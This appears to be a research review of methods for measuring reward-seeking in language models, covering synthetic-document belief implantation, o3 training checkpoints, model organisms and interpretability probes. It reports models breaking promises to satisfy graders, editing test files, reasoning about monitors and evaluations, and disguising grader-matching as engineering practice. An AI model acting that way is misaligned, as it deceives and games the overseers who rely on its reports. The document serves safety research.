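The researchers set three requirements for a change of belief. It must be precise, altering only what the model thinks the grader wants. The model must internalise it, acting on the claim as well as being able to recite it. The change must also be contrastive, distinguishing what the grader wants from what someone else wants.

The researchers added the contrast after a simpler version failed. In that version, each model read about the preference of only one authority. These model organisms already had a known loyalty, so the researchers expected each one to change its style most when the documents concerned the authority it wanted to please. Instead, the change was about the same size whichever authority the documents concerned. The models' written reasoning showed why. One organism that wanted to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favours comprehensions,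 reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions for that reason.

This is the belief transfer described earlier. Giving the other authority the opposite preference blocks this transfer, because a model that has learned that users like loops can't be writing comprehensions to please them.

Each copy therefore reads two sets of documents, one for the grader and one for the opposing authority, matched in number and length. The mirror copy reads the same two sets with the preferences swapped. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as the difference between the copies:

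$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a style such as comprehensions and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often $f$ appears in code from the copy that believes the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers $\neg f$. If comprehensions appear in 80% of that copy's answers and 30% of the answers from the copy that believes the reverse, the gap is 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over $D$'s.

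A plain difference in rates can hide a strong effect. A model that already uses double quotes 95% of the time can't increase that rate by more than 5 points, however much it wants to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore usually measure the gap in log-odds. If the style appears at rate $p$ in code from the copy whose grader prefers it, and at rate $q$ in code from the mirror copy, the gap is

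$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 95% to 99% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 84%, about 1.65. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the researchers add one success and one failure to every count. A style that appears in 0 of 300 answers counts as 1 in 302.

A simplified calculation shows what the mirror copy contributes. Suppose that learning the grader's preference moves the log-odds of a style by $g$ in the preferred direction, and learning the leadership's preference moves them by $d$. Let $b$ be the starting point, including any effect of having read thousands of documents about the style. If the effects simply add up, the copy in which the grader favours the style ends at $b + g - d$, and its mirror ends at $b - g + d$. The difference is

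$$\Delta_f = (b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d)$$

The starting point cancels out, so the gap doesn't depend on how often the model used the style before or on whether the documents drew its attention to the style. The gap is the grader's influence minus the leadership's, so a gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both or that it gives them equal weight.

### Documents about rewards, not about behaviour

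If the documents had described AI models writing comprehensions, a model might have copied that behavior regardless of who was supposed to give the rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore wrote only about what each authority rewards or prefers, not how models respond, and checked every description of an invented world by hand.

An earlier Anthropic experiment shows that this risk is real. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one in which Claude never reward hacks and one in which it does so whenever it can. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. The researchers trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

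The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents in which Claude hacks, and fell to 3.5% after the documents in which it doesn't. The rate for Haiku, a smaller model, rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. One mid-sized model didn't hack more after the first set. Where the effect appeared, more realistic further training removed most of it, including nearly all of the increase in deception.

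These documents claimed both that Claude always hacks and that hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward. A model that hacked more after reading them might have been imitating the Claude they described, or it might have been seeking reward and learned a new way to get it. Hu and colleagues didn't need to separate these explanations because they were asking whether documents can change behaviour at all, but anyone trying to measure reward-seeking would need to.

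The documents in which Claude never hacks reduced hacking but raised the share of answers with reasoning about maximising reward, from 0.5% to 2.2% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of these documents included the claim that following the user's intent earns the most reward. Documents about graders could likewise make a model reason about graders more often, even if they leave out behaviour. A grader gap may therefore overstate how much graders influenced the model before that training. Comparing models trained on the same documents avoids much of this problem.

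### Tests on models with known loyalties

To check whether the gap identifies the right authority, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they put the model in workspaces where the three authorities wanted different things, told it which one to serve, and kept only the runs in which it did so. They then had the reasoning rewritten so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own goal, and finetuned the model on the rewritten runs.

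Before contrastive training, the organisms mostly behaved as intended. When asked whom they optimised for, the grader organism named the grader in 99% of answers, the leadership organism named the leadership in 94%, and the user organism named users in 82%. In new conflicts of the same type as those in their training, each chose the action its authority preferred about 70% of the time.

Contrastive SDF recovered all three loyalties on 100 short Python tasks. For example, with the grader set against users, the grader organism's rate of using comprehensions differed by 81 points between the two copies. The researchers repeated the measurement on three other sets of tasks: longer programming exercises, coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, and a task the model can finish only after making a promise. The grader and leadership organisms still favoured their own authorities, but the user organism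 leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to the user organism rather than to their method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so training had to reverse an existing preference. OpenAI also trains its models to rank the company's rules above users' requests, and early versions of the user organism cited this ranking when they failed to side with the user. More varied training data reduced the problem. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers found them after seeing the result, and one of their own checks doesn't fit them. In the new conflicts, the user organism chose its own authority's action 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the grader organism and 70% for the leadership organism. With 54 samples each, these rates are effectively equal, so the user organism wasn't clearly the weakest at acting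 on its loyalty.

Still, training the model to please users moved its gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. So the method seems better at showing whether training made a model more or less attentive to its grader than at showing whether the model ranks its grader above its users.

### Code style over the course of o3's training

For the o3 experiment, Højmark and colleagues used RL-early, RL-late and two checkpoints between them. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to compare all six pairs of authorities on all three style choices, in both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, because the researchers expected ambiguous situations to make a model think more about grading. They scored only the style of the code.

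The average gap in the grader's favour over users, leadership and EU law rose in each case between RL-early and RL-late. After allowing for chance variation in the answers, Højmark and colleagues put the probability of a real increase at 1.000 for all three. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law also rose with a probability of 0.98.

The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise task, but the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.66 on the longer programming exercises and 0.17 on the coding tasks with an ethical dilemma. These probabilities leave out variation between finetuning runs, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions ended between 82% and 86%. That narrow range is reassuring,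 but the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents and used an earlier version of the recipe.

The models' reasoning suggests that the grader's influence grew. In the original four sets of tasks, later checkpoints generally mentioned the grader's preferences more often, while every checkpoint mentioned those of the other authorities very rarely or never. The steadiness of the other gaps doesn't prove that the grader's influence grew, because each gap is the difference between two authorities' influence. The grader gap would also widen, with the others unchanged, if users, leadership and EU law all lost influence by the same amount.

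When asked directly, all four checkpoints knew the preferences about equally well, so RL-late does not seem to have simply remembered the documents better. While coding, however, RL-late mentioned the preferences more often, even when the reasoning was the same length. In the longest fifth of the reasoning on the ten added sets of tasks, a preference from the documents appeared about 1% of the time at RL-early and 11% at RL-late.

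Højmark and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap using only answers in which the model had recalled a preference correctly. The gap still grew for every pairing with the grader. This control is limited, because it kept at most 1.1% of RL-early's answers on each of the added sets of tasks. It may also be too strict, because recalling the grader's preferences when they matter is part of what one would expect a reward-seeker to do.

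Results from the model organisms support that reading. Each organism remembered its own authority's preferences best. In the most extreme case, the leadership organism was trained on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions and the leadership favoured loops. When asked what EU law preferred, it answered correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 100% after training on the EU documents alone. In 18% of answers in a later run of the same test, it recalled both preferences, reasoned about what the leadership would want to hear, and gave the leadership's preference instead.

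Some other explanations had less support. The rise also appeared in plain rates, so the log-odds scale didn't create it. RL-late rated the documents as less realistic than RL-early did, but by less than 1 point on a 20-point scale, and the drop was similar for all four authorities.

Another possible explanation is that graders and code style are closely related topics, so a model that has become a better programmer might think of the grader more readily than of users, without caring more about the grader's approval. The researchers suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, the official Python style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code style, but they haven't run that test. The rise on most of the ethical conflicts makes this explanation less likely, though the models were still writing Python there.

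### Keeping a promise

Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about honesty, because quotation marks matter little. These documents described situations in which a rule prevents a model from finishing its task. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader rewards finishing by any means, including secretly breaking the rule, while OpenAI's leadership wants the model to admit failure. The documents for the other copy swapped what the grader rewards with what the leadership wants.

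The test was a coding task that the model couldn't complete without a restricted editing tool. A supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if the model promised never to use the tool. The researchers ran the test about 300 times for each copy and counted how often the copy promised and then used the tool anyway.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in rates | Gap in log-odds |
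|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| RL-late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column converts the published rates into log-odds. For RL-late, the calculation is

$$\log\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \log\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 1.90 + 2.31 \approx 4.2$$

The change of belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for RL-late and by about 2 for RL-early.

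Both copies had the same task, and the prompt offered no points for either choice, so the difference has to come from what the documents taught them. In one published run, RL-late recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It works out that the grader runs tests and would fail an unfinished solution, calls its plan "explicit deception", and carries it out. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

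Both RL-early copies broke their promises much less often than RL-early had before reading any documents, including the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing. Without the mirror copy for comparison, that copy's result would suggest that RL-early does the opposite of what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about promises and honesty made both copies more honest. Comparing the two copies cancels out that effect.

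RL-late already broke its promises often, and this changed little when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing. When they described a grader that rewards honesty, the rate fell sharply, and the model kept its word in 91% of runs even though the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Reward-seeking made the model more honest in that case, but its honesty depended on what it thought the grader was checking. In the log-falsification test, the gap was again small for RL-early and large for RL-late.

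The honesty documents come closer to describing behaviour than the code style documents do, because they depict the same kind of dilemma as the test. But both copies read about both ways of resolving the dilemma, and only the source of the reward differed, so simple imitation doesn't easily explain the 78-point gap.

### Models that learned to cheat

All the o3 checkpoints come from one training run, so evidence from other models is valuable. Redwood Research trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that rewarded them whenever the tests passed. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues tested these models and the unmodified originals with the same documents and settings.

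On comprehensions in the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the increase suggests that training on hackable tasks taught the models something broader than one trick. The gpt-oss-120b hacker also still cheated after finetuning on the documents. When given a test that no honest program could pass, it got the test to pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model.

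The smaller rise for Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret. It fits Redwood's impression that this model had taken less from its training, but it may also be smaller because OpenAI's leadership and an OpenAI grader are odd authorities for another company's model. Some of Kimi's gaps on the promise task were negative, but its log-odds there are very uncertain because it almost never catches errors in that task, whatever it has read.

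### What the method might be getting wrong

Every measurement is made on a finetuned copy, but the conclusions are about the original model. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the two on a broad range of unrelated prompts, and other research suggests that finetuning on documents can have wider effects. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that finetuning a small model on documents about a single false fact made it worse at telling real things from fictional ones, though its scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. Hu and colleagues did see a loss of ability, including less accurate Python code. A model that is worse at telling what is real might accept a strange claim about its grader that the original would have dismissed.

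A model can also pass tests of belief without the belief having all the effects researchers expect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. The model then defended reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. A similar statement in the prompt keeps a model from becoming generally misaligned when it learns to hack, and the researchers hoped the documents would do the same. Instead, the model became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A second set of documents, linking reward hacking to a particular school of ethics, did shape what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can create new associations but, at this scale, does not easily override old ones.

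This is less of a problem for code style, since few models will have had firm beliefs about which quotation marks OpenAI's grader prefers. It could matter more for honesty, where a model trained to pass tests may already believe that graders reward finished work. RL-late's results suggest that the documents did overcome that belief, at least on one task, because the model's behaviour changed most when the documents contradicted the belief.

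The copies might also have been pretending to believe the implanted information. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs from invented documents may be a kind of role-play, or may hold only in some contexts. Højmark and colleagues used language models to search about 80,000 answers for suspicion that the implanted information was a test, and read the ones flagged most strongly. They found one answer in which a model wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. The search could not detect doubts that a model didn't write down.

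Comparing authorities works best when the model considers both of their preferences. In one published run, RL-late recalls that the grader prefers single quotes and uses them, but never mentions that the leadership prefers double quotes. It may have chosen the grader's preference over the leadership's, or followed the only preference it recalled. The honesty run, in which it weighed both, is stronger evidence of a choice. Models also used what they had learned less reliably in more complex settings, so the method may work poorly on the long projects where reward-seeking would do the most harm.

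This makes a small gap hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable. If a new model shows no gap, it might not be reward-seeking, or it might need better documents.

A large gap doesn't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Both kinds of reward-seeker would have broken the promise, because the documents changed what the grader likes but not what its scores lead to.

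## Does stating the grader's preference in the prompt give the same result?

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt did not give the same result as changing the model's beliefs with invented documents. Højmark and colleagues told RL-early and RL-late that the grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer the opposite, then swapped the two and compared the answers. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, but RL-late did not consistently favour it more than RL-early did. Prompting takes far less work than the document method, which required training 144 copies across the four o3 checkpoints, each on about 9,200 documents.

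They concluded that the prompt method is "a detector, not a measure", meaning it can show that a grader's preferences influence a model's behavior, but not whether they influence one checkpoint more than another. In the summary on OpenAI's blog, Højmark and colleagues went further, writing that such experiments "are bound to fail" as reliable measurement.

### A conflict written into the prompt

The prompt test used the same short Python tasks as the document method. The researchers added text to each task stating that one authority rewards a style and another rewards its opposite. The authorities were the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and the styles were the three covered in the documents. The researchers again compared the two directions, but reported the gaps in rates rather than log-odds.

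Each model gave 1,800 answers to each version of the prompt, 100 for each combination of three pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions.

The researchers tried the block in each of o3's message channels (system, developer and user) and varied its wording at random. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the most weight and user messages the least.

The researchers also had to get the models to pay attention to the block. Given an easy coding question, the models often wrote the function without considering anyone's preferences. So they added a sentence to the system and developer messages, which they call the recall hint, asking the model to reason explicitly about each authority's preferences before acting. With the hint, the models discussed the preferences far more often. Part of that increase may come from a difference in wording, because the prompts without the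 hint used older wording that described the grader's preferred style but didn't mention any effect on reward. The hint also makes the prompt stranger, since people who need a simple function rarely ask the programmer to weigh the preferences of graders and executives.

Finally, the researchers ran each version with and without a "metagaming prefix", a short piece of metadata at the start of the user message that named the task "subtle_bug". Models often reason about whether an odd scenario is a test, but they tend not to do so with ordinary programming questions. The prefix reliably triggered this reasoning here too.

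### Personas that the test recovered

To check that the test could detect a preference, Højmark and colleagues stated one at the start of the system and developer messages. It was a "primary directive" to maximise, at all costs, either the grader's reward, user satisfaction or the satisfaction of OpenAI's leadership. Each persona's gap was largest when the block set that persona's authority against another. Most of these gaps were above 90 points when the block was in the user message. The pattern held in every channel, with and without the prefix.

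This check is easier to pass than the one used for the document method, where the loyalty came from earlier finetuning and nothing in the prompt told the model whom to please. Here, the prompt contained both the directive and the conflict, so a model with no interest in its grader would pass if it followed instructions. The result rules out a mechanical fault, such as a block that the models could not understand, but it doesn't show that the test would detect a loyalty produced by training.

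### Gaps that depend on the channel

Without a persona, both o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader in every channel, with and without the prefix. Both also ranked OpenAI's leadership above users. GPT-5.5, a later, safety-trained OpenAI model, shifted clearly towards the grader when the block was in the developer message but only weakly when it was in the user message.

The table gives the gaps in the grader's favour, in percentage points, with the block in the user message.

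| Model | Grader set against | Without the prefix | With the prefix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-early | Users | 50 | 63 | 56 |
| RL-late | Users | 66 | 73 | 69 |
| RL-early | OpenAI's leadership | 45 | 56 | 50 |
| RL-late | OpenAI's leadership | 45 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | Users | 40 | −5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's leadership | 19 | −9 | 5 |

With the block in the user message, the gap against users grew by 13 points between RL-early and RL-late, while the gap against leadership hardly changed. With the block in the system or developer message, RL-early had the larger gap against both. A researcher who tested only one placement might therefore conclude that training had made the model more attentive to its grader, or less, depending on the placement. On the same Python tasks, the document method gave a probability of 1.000 for a rise against users and against leadership.

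In the most extreme case, one added line of metadata changed GPT-5.5 from favouring the grader over users by 40 points to slightly favouring users. The same line raised all four o3 gaps in the table. The user message had the most effect on the o3 checkpoints, while the developer message had the most effect on GPT-5.5. Højmark and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5's training in ranking instructions explains this difference, but they didn't test the idea.

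They then compared the two checkpoints on five other tests, all of which also relied on the prompt or the task environment:

- the Python tasks, with a statement of the grader's preferred style and a direct request from the user for the opposite one;
- a workspace of documents in which the user, the grader and the leadership want different things;
- the odd-or-even number task;
- a longer coding task with a grading script hidden among the files, which the prompt sometimes pointed to;
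- direct questions about whom the model tries to please.

RL-early looked more reward-seeking on two of these five tests, RL-late on two, and they tied on the fifth. Chance alone would give about the same split, so it is not evidence that reward-seeking rose or fell. The tests also measure quite different behaviors. A model could easily become more inclined to search a folder for the grader's script without becoming more inclined to say that it works for the grader.

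The models' transcripts did not settle the matter. Højmark and colleagues had another language model label whether a checkpoint said it was trying to satisfy a grader, and whether its final action seemed aimed at a grader. In two of three groups of tests, both checkpoints had about the same rates. In the third, the prompt test itself, RL-early had higher rates on both labels. But RL-late searched for grading scripts more often in the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The researchers call the labels noisy and treat them only as rough indications.

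### Metagaming during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues think the most likely reason for the confusion is metagaming, which is reasoning about outside oversight that grew during o3's training. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a character's move.

Metagaming is broader than recognising a test. In a transcript that OpenAI published in March 2026, RL-late is told not to use code for its calculations. It considers using code anyway, reasons that whoever monitors the conversation would see it, and decides to comply. This reasoning is metagaming whether the conversation is a test, part of training or ordinary use, and whether or not anyone is actually monitoring it.

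By the end of the capabilities training, the model was about ten times as likely to say, during an alignment test, that it was probably in one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya never saw that remark on tests of engineering skill, so it hadn't spread to every kind of task. When asked afterwards to tell test transcripts from real ones, the model did not get much better over the same period. It seems to have become more inclined to think about tests without getting much better at recognising them.

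The growth was easy to overlook because the model used odd words. Besides "reward" and "scoreboard", it came to use "watchers" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers found such terms only by reading many transcripts. Across five alignment tests, it wrote "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", and used it for almost anything related to deception or evaluation.

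Metagaming also depended on the consequences of the score. In one of the five tests, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In a second version, a low score blocks deployment instead. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training only in the first version. The block in the prompt test similarly adds a conflict to an otherwise simple task, so it could be expected to provoke the same kind of reasoning. Later training did not reliably remove metagaming. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5% of answers at RL-late to 54.5% in the production model, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

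Højmark and colleagues also found more metagaming at RL-late than at RL-early on their prompt test. In one transcript, the block lists double quotes as the grader's preference and single quotes as the leadership's. RL-late first reasons that it needs double quotes to score well. It then considers whether the dataset tests if a model will "abide by higher-ranking authority even at cost of grade", decides to please OpenAI, and submits single quotes. GPT-5.5, given a similar conflict, wrote "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

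In a third example, the model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. The prompt test would count this answer as favouring users. But the model has ignored the grader described in the prompt to please the one it thinks is real, which is reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. A model that got better at guessing what its real grader wanted could therefore show a smaller gap on this test. This is their soundest objection to the method, because it would hold even if all their results had matched their expectations. The researchers picked these transcripts for their clarity, and such clear cases were rare.

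### Could metagaming have hidden a rise?

The explanation fits GPT-5.5 fairly well. Højmark and colleagues counted the answers in which a model recognised the conflict as a test of its preferences and then went against the stated grader. GPT-5.5 did this much more often when the block was in the user message, where the prefix reversed its gaps. It may simply trust a claim about graders less when it comes from a user.

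Such answers were too rare on the o3 checkpoints to account for much. If 2% of RL-late's answers switched from the grader's style to the other one for this reason, the rate would fall by 2 points in one direction of the comparison and rise by 2 in the other, so the gap would shrink by 4 points. With the block in the developer or system message, RL-late would have to make up those 4 points and still show a clear rise.

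Højmark and colleagues suspect that there are more cases than the model writes down. They also note that when a model metagames, its reasoning becomes long and wanders between competing theories of what the task is for, so nobody can say which thought produced the answer. That is a good reason to distrust the labels on the transcripts, but a weaker reason to distrust the gaps. The researchers compute the gaps by swapping the two preferences and counting quotation marks, which doesn't require reading the reasoning. Wandering reasoning would shrink a gap only if it made the answer depend less on the block.

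The prefix, which was designed to make the o3 checkpoints think about the test, offers a partial check. If thinking about the test drew them away from the stated grader, the prefix should have lowered their gaps. With the block in the user message, it raised them by 13 and 11 points for RL-early and by 7 and 5 for RL-late, so on average it moved these checkpoints toward the stated grader. The smaller increase at RL-late could mean that this checkpoint was already metagaming without being prompted, or that metagaming led it to go against the grader's preference a little more often.

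Højmark and colleagues also propose another explanation, that RL-late follows written instructions less well. On IFEval, a standard instruction-following test unrelated to graders, it did worse than RL-early whichever channel the instructions were in. Its gaps were also smaller when a persona told it explicitly whom to serve, especially when the persona favoured users over the grader. A model that responds less to anything in its prompt will show smaller gaps whatever its preferences.

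One could correct for this by treating each model's gap with a persona as the largest shift the block can produce. In an invented example, RL-early has a gap of 45 points without a persona and 95 with one, while RL-late has gaps of 40 and 80. RL-early then reaches 47% of its largest shift and RL-late 50%, so their ranking reverses. With the block in the user message, most persona gaps were above 90 points, so the correction would change little. However, an order to obey "at all costs" may produce a large gap even in a model that has become less sensitive to gentler cues. Højmark and colleagues think that weaker instruction-following accounts for only part of the result.

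### Judging a method by the answer it gives

Højmark and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting the prompt test. One is that they expected reward-seeking to grow with training, and the document method showed this growth but the prompt method did not.

This reasoning may be circular. If researchers tried ten methods, none better than a coin toss, and kept only those that showed the expected rise, about five would remain, and all would agree. A method trusted because it shows the rise can't also serve as evidence of the rise. Højmark and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They write that the signals they could read in the transcripts are what one would expect if reward-seeking had grown and metagaming had hidden it, but also if reward-seeking had not grown, so those signals "do little to separate" the two possibilities.

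Some evidence for the document method doesn't depend on the trend. The method mostly recovered the loyalties of the trained model organisms and, more importantly, ranked Redwood Research's two reward hackers above the models they came from. The reward hackers learned their behavior through reinforcement learning, as the o3 checkpoints did, and people outside the team trained them. The prompt test has passed no comparable check.

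The three coding styles also gave similar results with the document method. If all three reflect one disposition, two authorities that differ widely in their influence on quotation marks should also differ widely in their influence on comprehensions. The correlations between styles were mostly close to 1 for the trained organisms and the gpt-oss-120b hacker. But each correlation is based on only three pairs of authorities, and for the unmodified Kimi K2.5, which had tiny gaps between authorities, the uncertainty covered almost the whole range from −1 to 1.

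Implanting the facts through documents also means the evaluation prompt states no conflict that a model could notice. The researchers found no answer in which an o3 checkpoint voiced suspicion of the implanted facts. But the checkpoints still wondered whether they were being tested. In one answer, the model guessed that the environment might be checking whether it would put code quality above its promise to a supervisor. The guess was wrong, and it still relied on the false belief about the grader.

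### What a defender of the prompt test could say

Prompting doesn't change the weights, so any disposition that appears belongs to the model under study. Finetuning on documents can damage the dispositions it is meant to measure. In new conflicts, the three model organisms chose their own authority's action about 70% of the time before contrastive training and 37–46% after it, though they still chose it about three times as often as they sided with either of the other authorities. After the documents, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test files in only 2% of runs, the same as the original model, and instead cheated by writing special cases into its solution. If the documents weakened one o3 checkpoint's dispositions more than another's, some of the difference between them would come from the method.

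A defender could add that prompts sometimes show the rise without any finetuning. The gap between grader and users grew from RL-early to RL-late when the block was in the user message. In Schoen's fuller study of the number task, RL-late followed the hint more often than RL-early under every wording. These results suggest that the problem may be partly this particular prompt, with its recall hint and odd block, and that a prompt resembling something a model would meet by chance might work better.

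The two methods may also have measured different parts of the same change. The recall hint prompts both checkpoints to consider every authority, so it should remove much of any difference in how readily they consider the grader. The documents don't prompt this, and later checkpoints brought up the grader's preferences more often while coding. Training may therefore have made the model consider its grader more readily without making it give the grader's preferences more weight when it does. That would widen the gap measured with documents and leave the gap measured with prompts roughly unchanged.

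The gap grew among answers that correctly recalled a preference, which counts against this reading. But that control kept so few of RL-early's answers that several tasks dropped out, so the reading remains possible. If it is right, it changes what the o3 result means. A model that thinks of its grader more often is still a problem for developers, but they might be able to reduce the problem by changing what reminds the model of grading.

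The document method also got more work than the prompt test. Højmark and colleagues refined it repeatedly, and any revision that makes a method's answers clearer may also push them towards the expected ones. They chose the learning rate and the number of passes through the documents using the two gpt-oss models rather than o3, which reduces that worry. However, they trained the o3 checkpoints differently, by updating all the weights instead of adding a small set of new ones. The prompt test had three channels (a hint, a prefix and five alternatives), and nobody appears to have refined it until it gave the right answer on models whose answer was already known.

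### How far the verdict holds

Højmark and colleagues are right that the prompt gap can't rank these checkpoints. The ranking reversed when the same block moved from the user message to the developer message, and nobody has shown which placement gives the true order. The reversal would rule out this prompt as a measure even if training had left reward-seeking unchanged, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the expected trend or the document results.

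Calling the test a detector is generous. A detector has to give a negative result when the trait is absent, and the only negative results here came from personas told to favour someone else. All three unmodified models favoured the grader in at least some conditions, and nobody ran the test on a model known to be indifferent to graders. An obedient model might also shift, because it could read a statement that the grader rewards double quotes as part of the task specification. The result for o3 is believable mostly because other evidence agrees with it, including the transcripts in which the checkpoints talk about maximising reward and the grader gap from the documents.

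Running the prompt test on Redwood's hackers and on the trained organisms would help settle this. Researchers already have independent reasons to think the hackers are more reward-seeking than the models they came from. If the prompt gap were larger for the hackers in every channel, the method would deserve more credit, and the disagreement over o3 would need another explanation. If it weren't, researchers could reject the method for failing on models whose order they knew.

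The fake documents may not keep their advantage for long. In a reply to a comment on the LessWrong version of the work, one of its authors expected that training on them might not scale to models that are better at reflecting on what they know. The author added that Højmark and colleagues had so far benefited from a lack of pressure against their technique, and thought it likely that present-day models "could be trained to become highly aware of false facts". Such a model could treat an invented memo much as GPT-5.5 treated the block in its prompt. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists better ways of changing a model's beliefs as an unsolved problem. It also describes an alternative, looking inside the network for the step at which the model checks who is grading, which would not require the model to believe anything false.

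## Does concern with grading carry over from training to ordinary use?

Researchers can examine a model's internals without having to convince it of anything false. Anthropic has begun doing this to find signs that its models think about graders, and it reports the results in system cards, the documents on safety and capabilities that accompany its new models. It published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards.

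The work on Opus 4.8 drew on the model's written reasoning, which early in training sometimes mentioned a grader even though the prompt did not. Most of these tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, with hints that no ordinary user was present, such as a bare machine with one usable application. In one task, the model had to write a shop's post without hashtags, and it listed what "the grader probably checks". In another, the user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be running behind and considered how to satisfy the grader, rather than asking what the user meant.

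Anthropic saw no clear cases of concern with grading in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its success than earlier models. The model might have stopped thinking about graders, or only stopped writing about them.

### Reading thoughts that the model doesn't write

To tell these apart, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a network's activations at one point in a text into a short description in words. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, decoded the activations at 50 random points in each, and used a Claude model to assess whether the descriptions reflected reasoning about a grader. This produced the 5% figure given earlier. Another classifier flagged the model as trying to game the grader in 0.5% of all the episodes, including some whose prompts did discuss grading.

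Anthropic doesn't treat these figures as precise rates, and they could be too low or too high. If reasoning about the grader takes up 1% of an episode, 50 random readings will miss it about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$), so the true share of episodes with such reasoning could be well above 5%. But if the method wrongly reported a grader in one reading out of every 1,000, then over 50 readings it would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%, of episodes in which the model never considered one.

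Anthropic's other early experiments gave it some confidence that the tool wasn't simply inventing these thoughts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

In the June card, Anthropic studied a version of Mythos 5 that differs from the released model in ways that could change the results. It sorted coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their language-model grader. It also distinguished "nominal" awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Both were much more common in the environments that were easy to exploit, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else.

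In one episode, the project's saved history contained a finished reference solution, and the task didn't forbid the model to consult it. The model recognised that the task was graded and used the solution, but it justified its choice as ordinary engineering and didn't mention the reference to the user. The tool's description at the point of that justification included "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'".

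Such descriptions can mislead. In a different conversation, the model calmly declined to consent to retraining and ruled out sabotage, but the tool described it as considering sabotage. Anthropic warned against taking that description as the model's real position, because it may have reflected the theme of the conversation.

As a check, the researchers also built linear probes. They ran the model on the words "The Assistant is writing code:" and on longer versions, one of which added that the code came from a training episode and that a language model would judge its style. The difference between the activations at the final colon gives a direction, $v$, which represents the added idea. For any point in a transcript, the probe's reading is

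$$\cos(a - \bar{a},\ v)$$

where $a$ is the activation at that point and $\bar{a}$ is the average of all the activations collected. The reading is 1 if the activation differs from the average in exactly the direction of $v$, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

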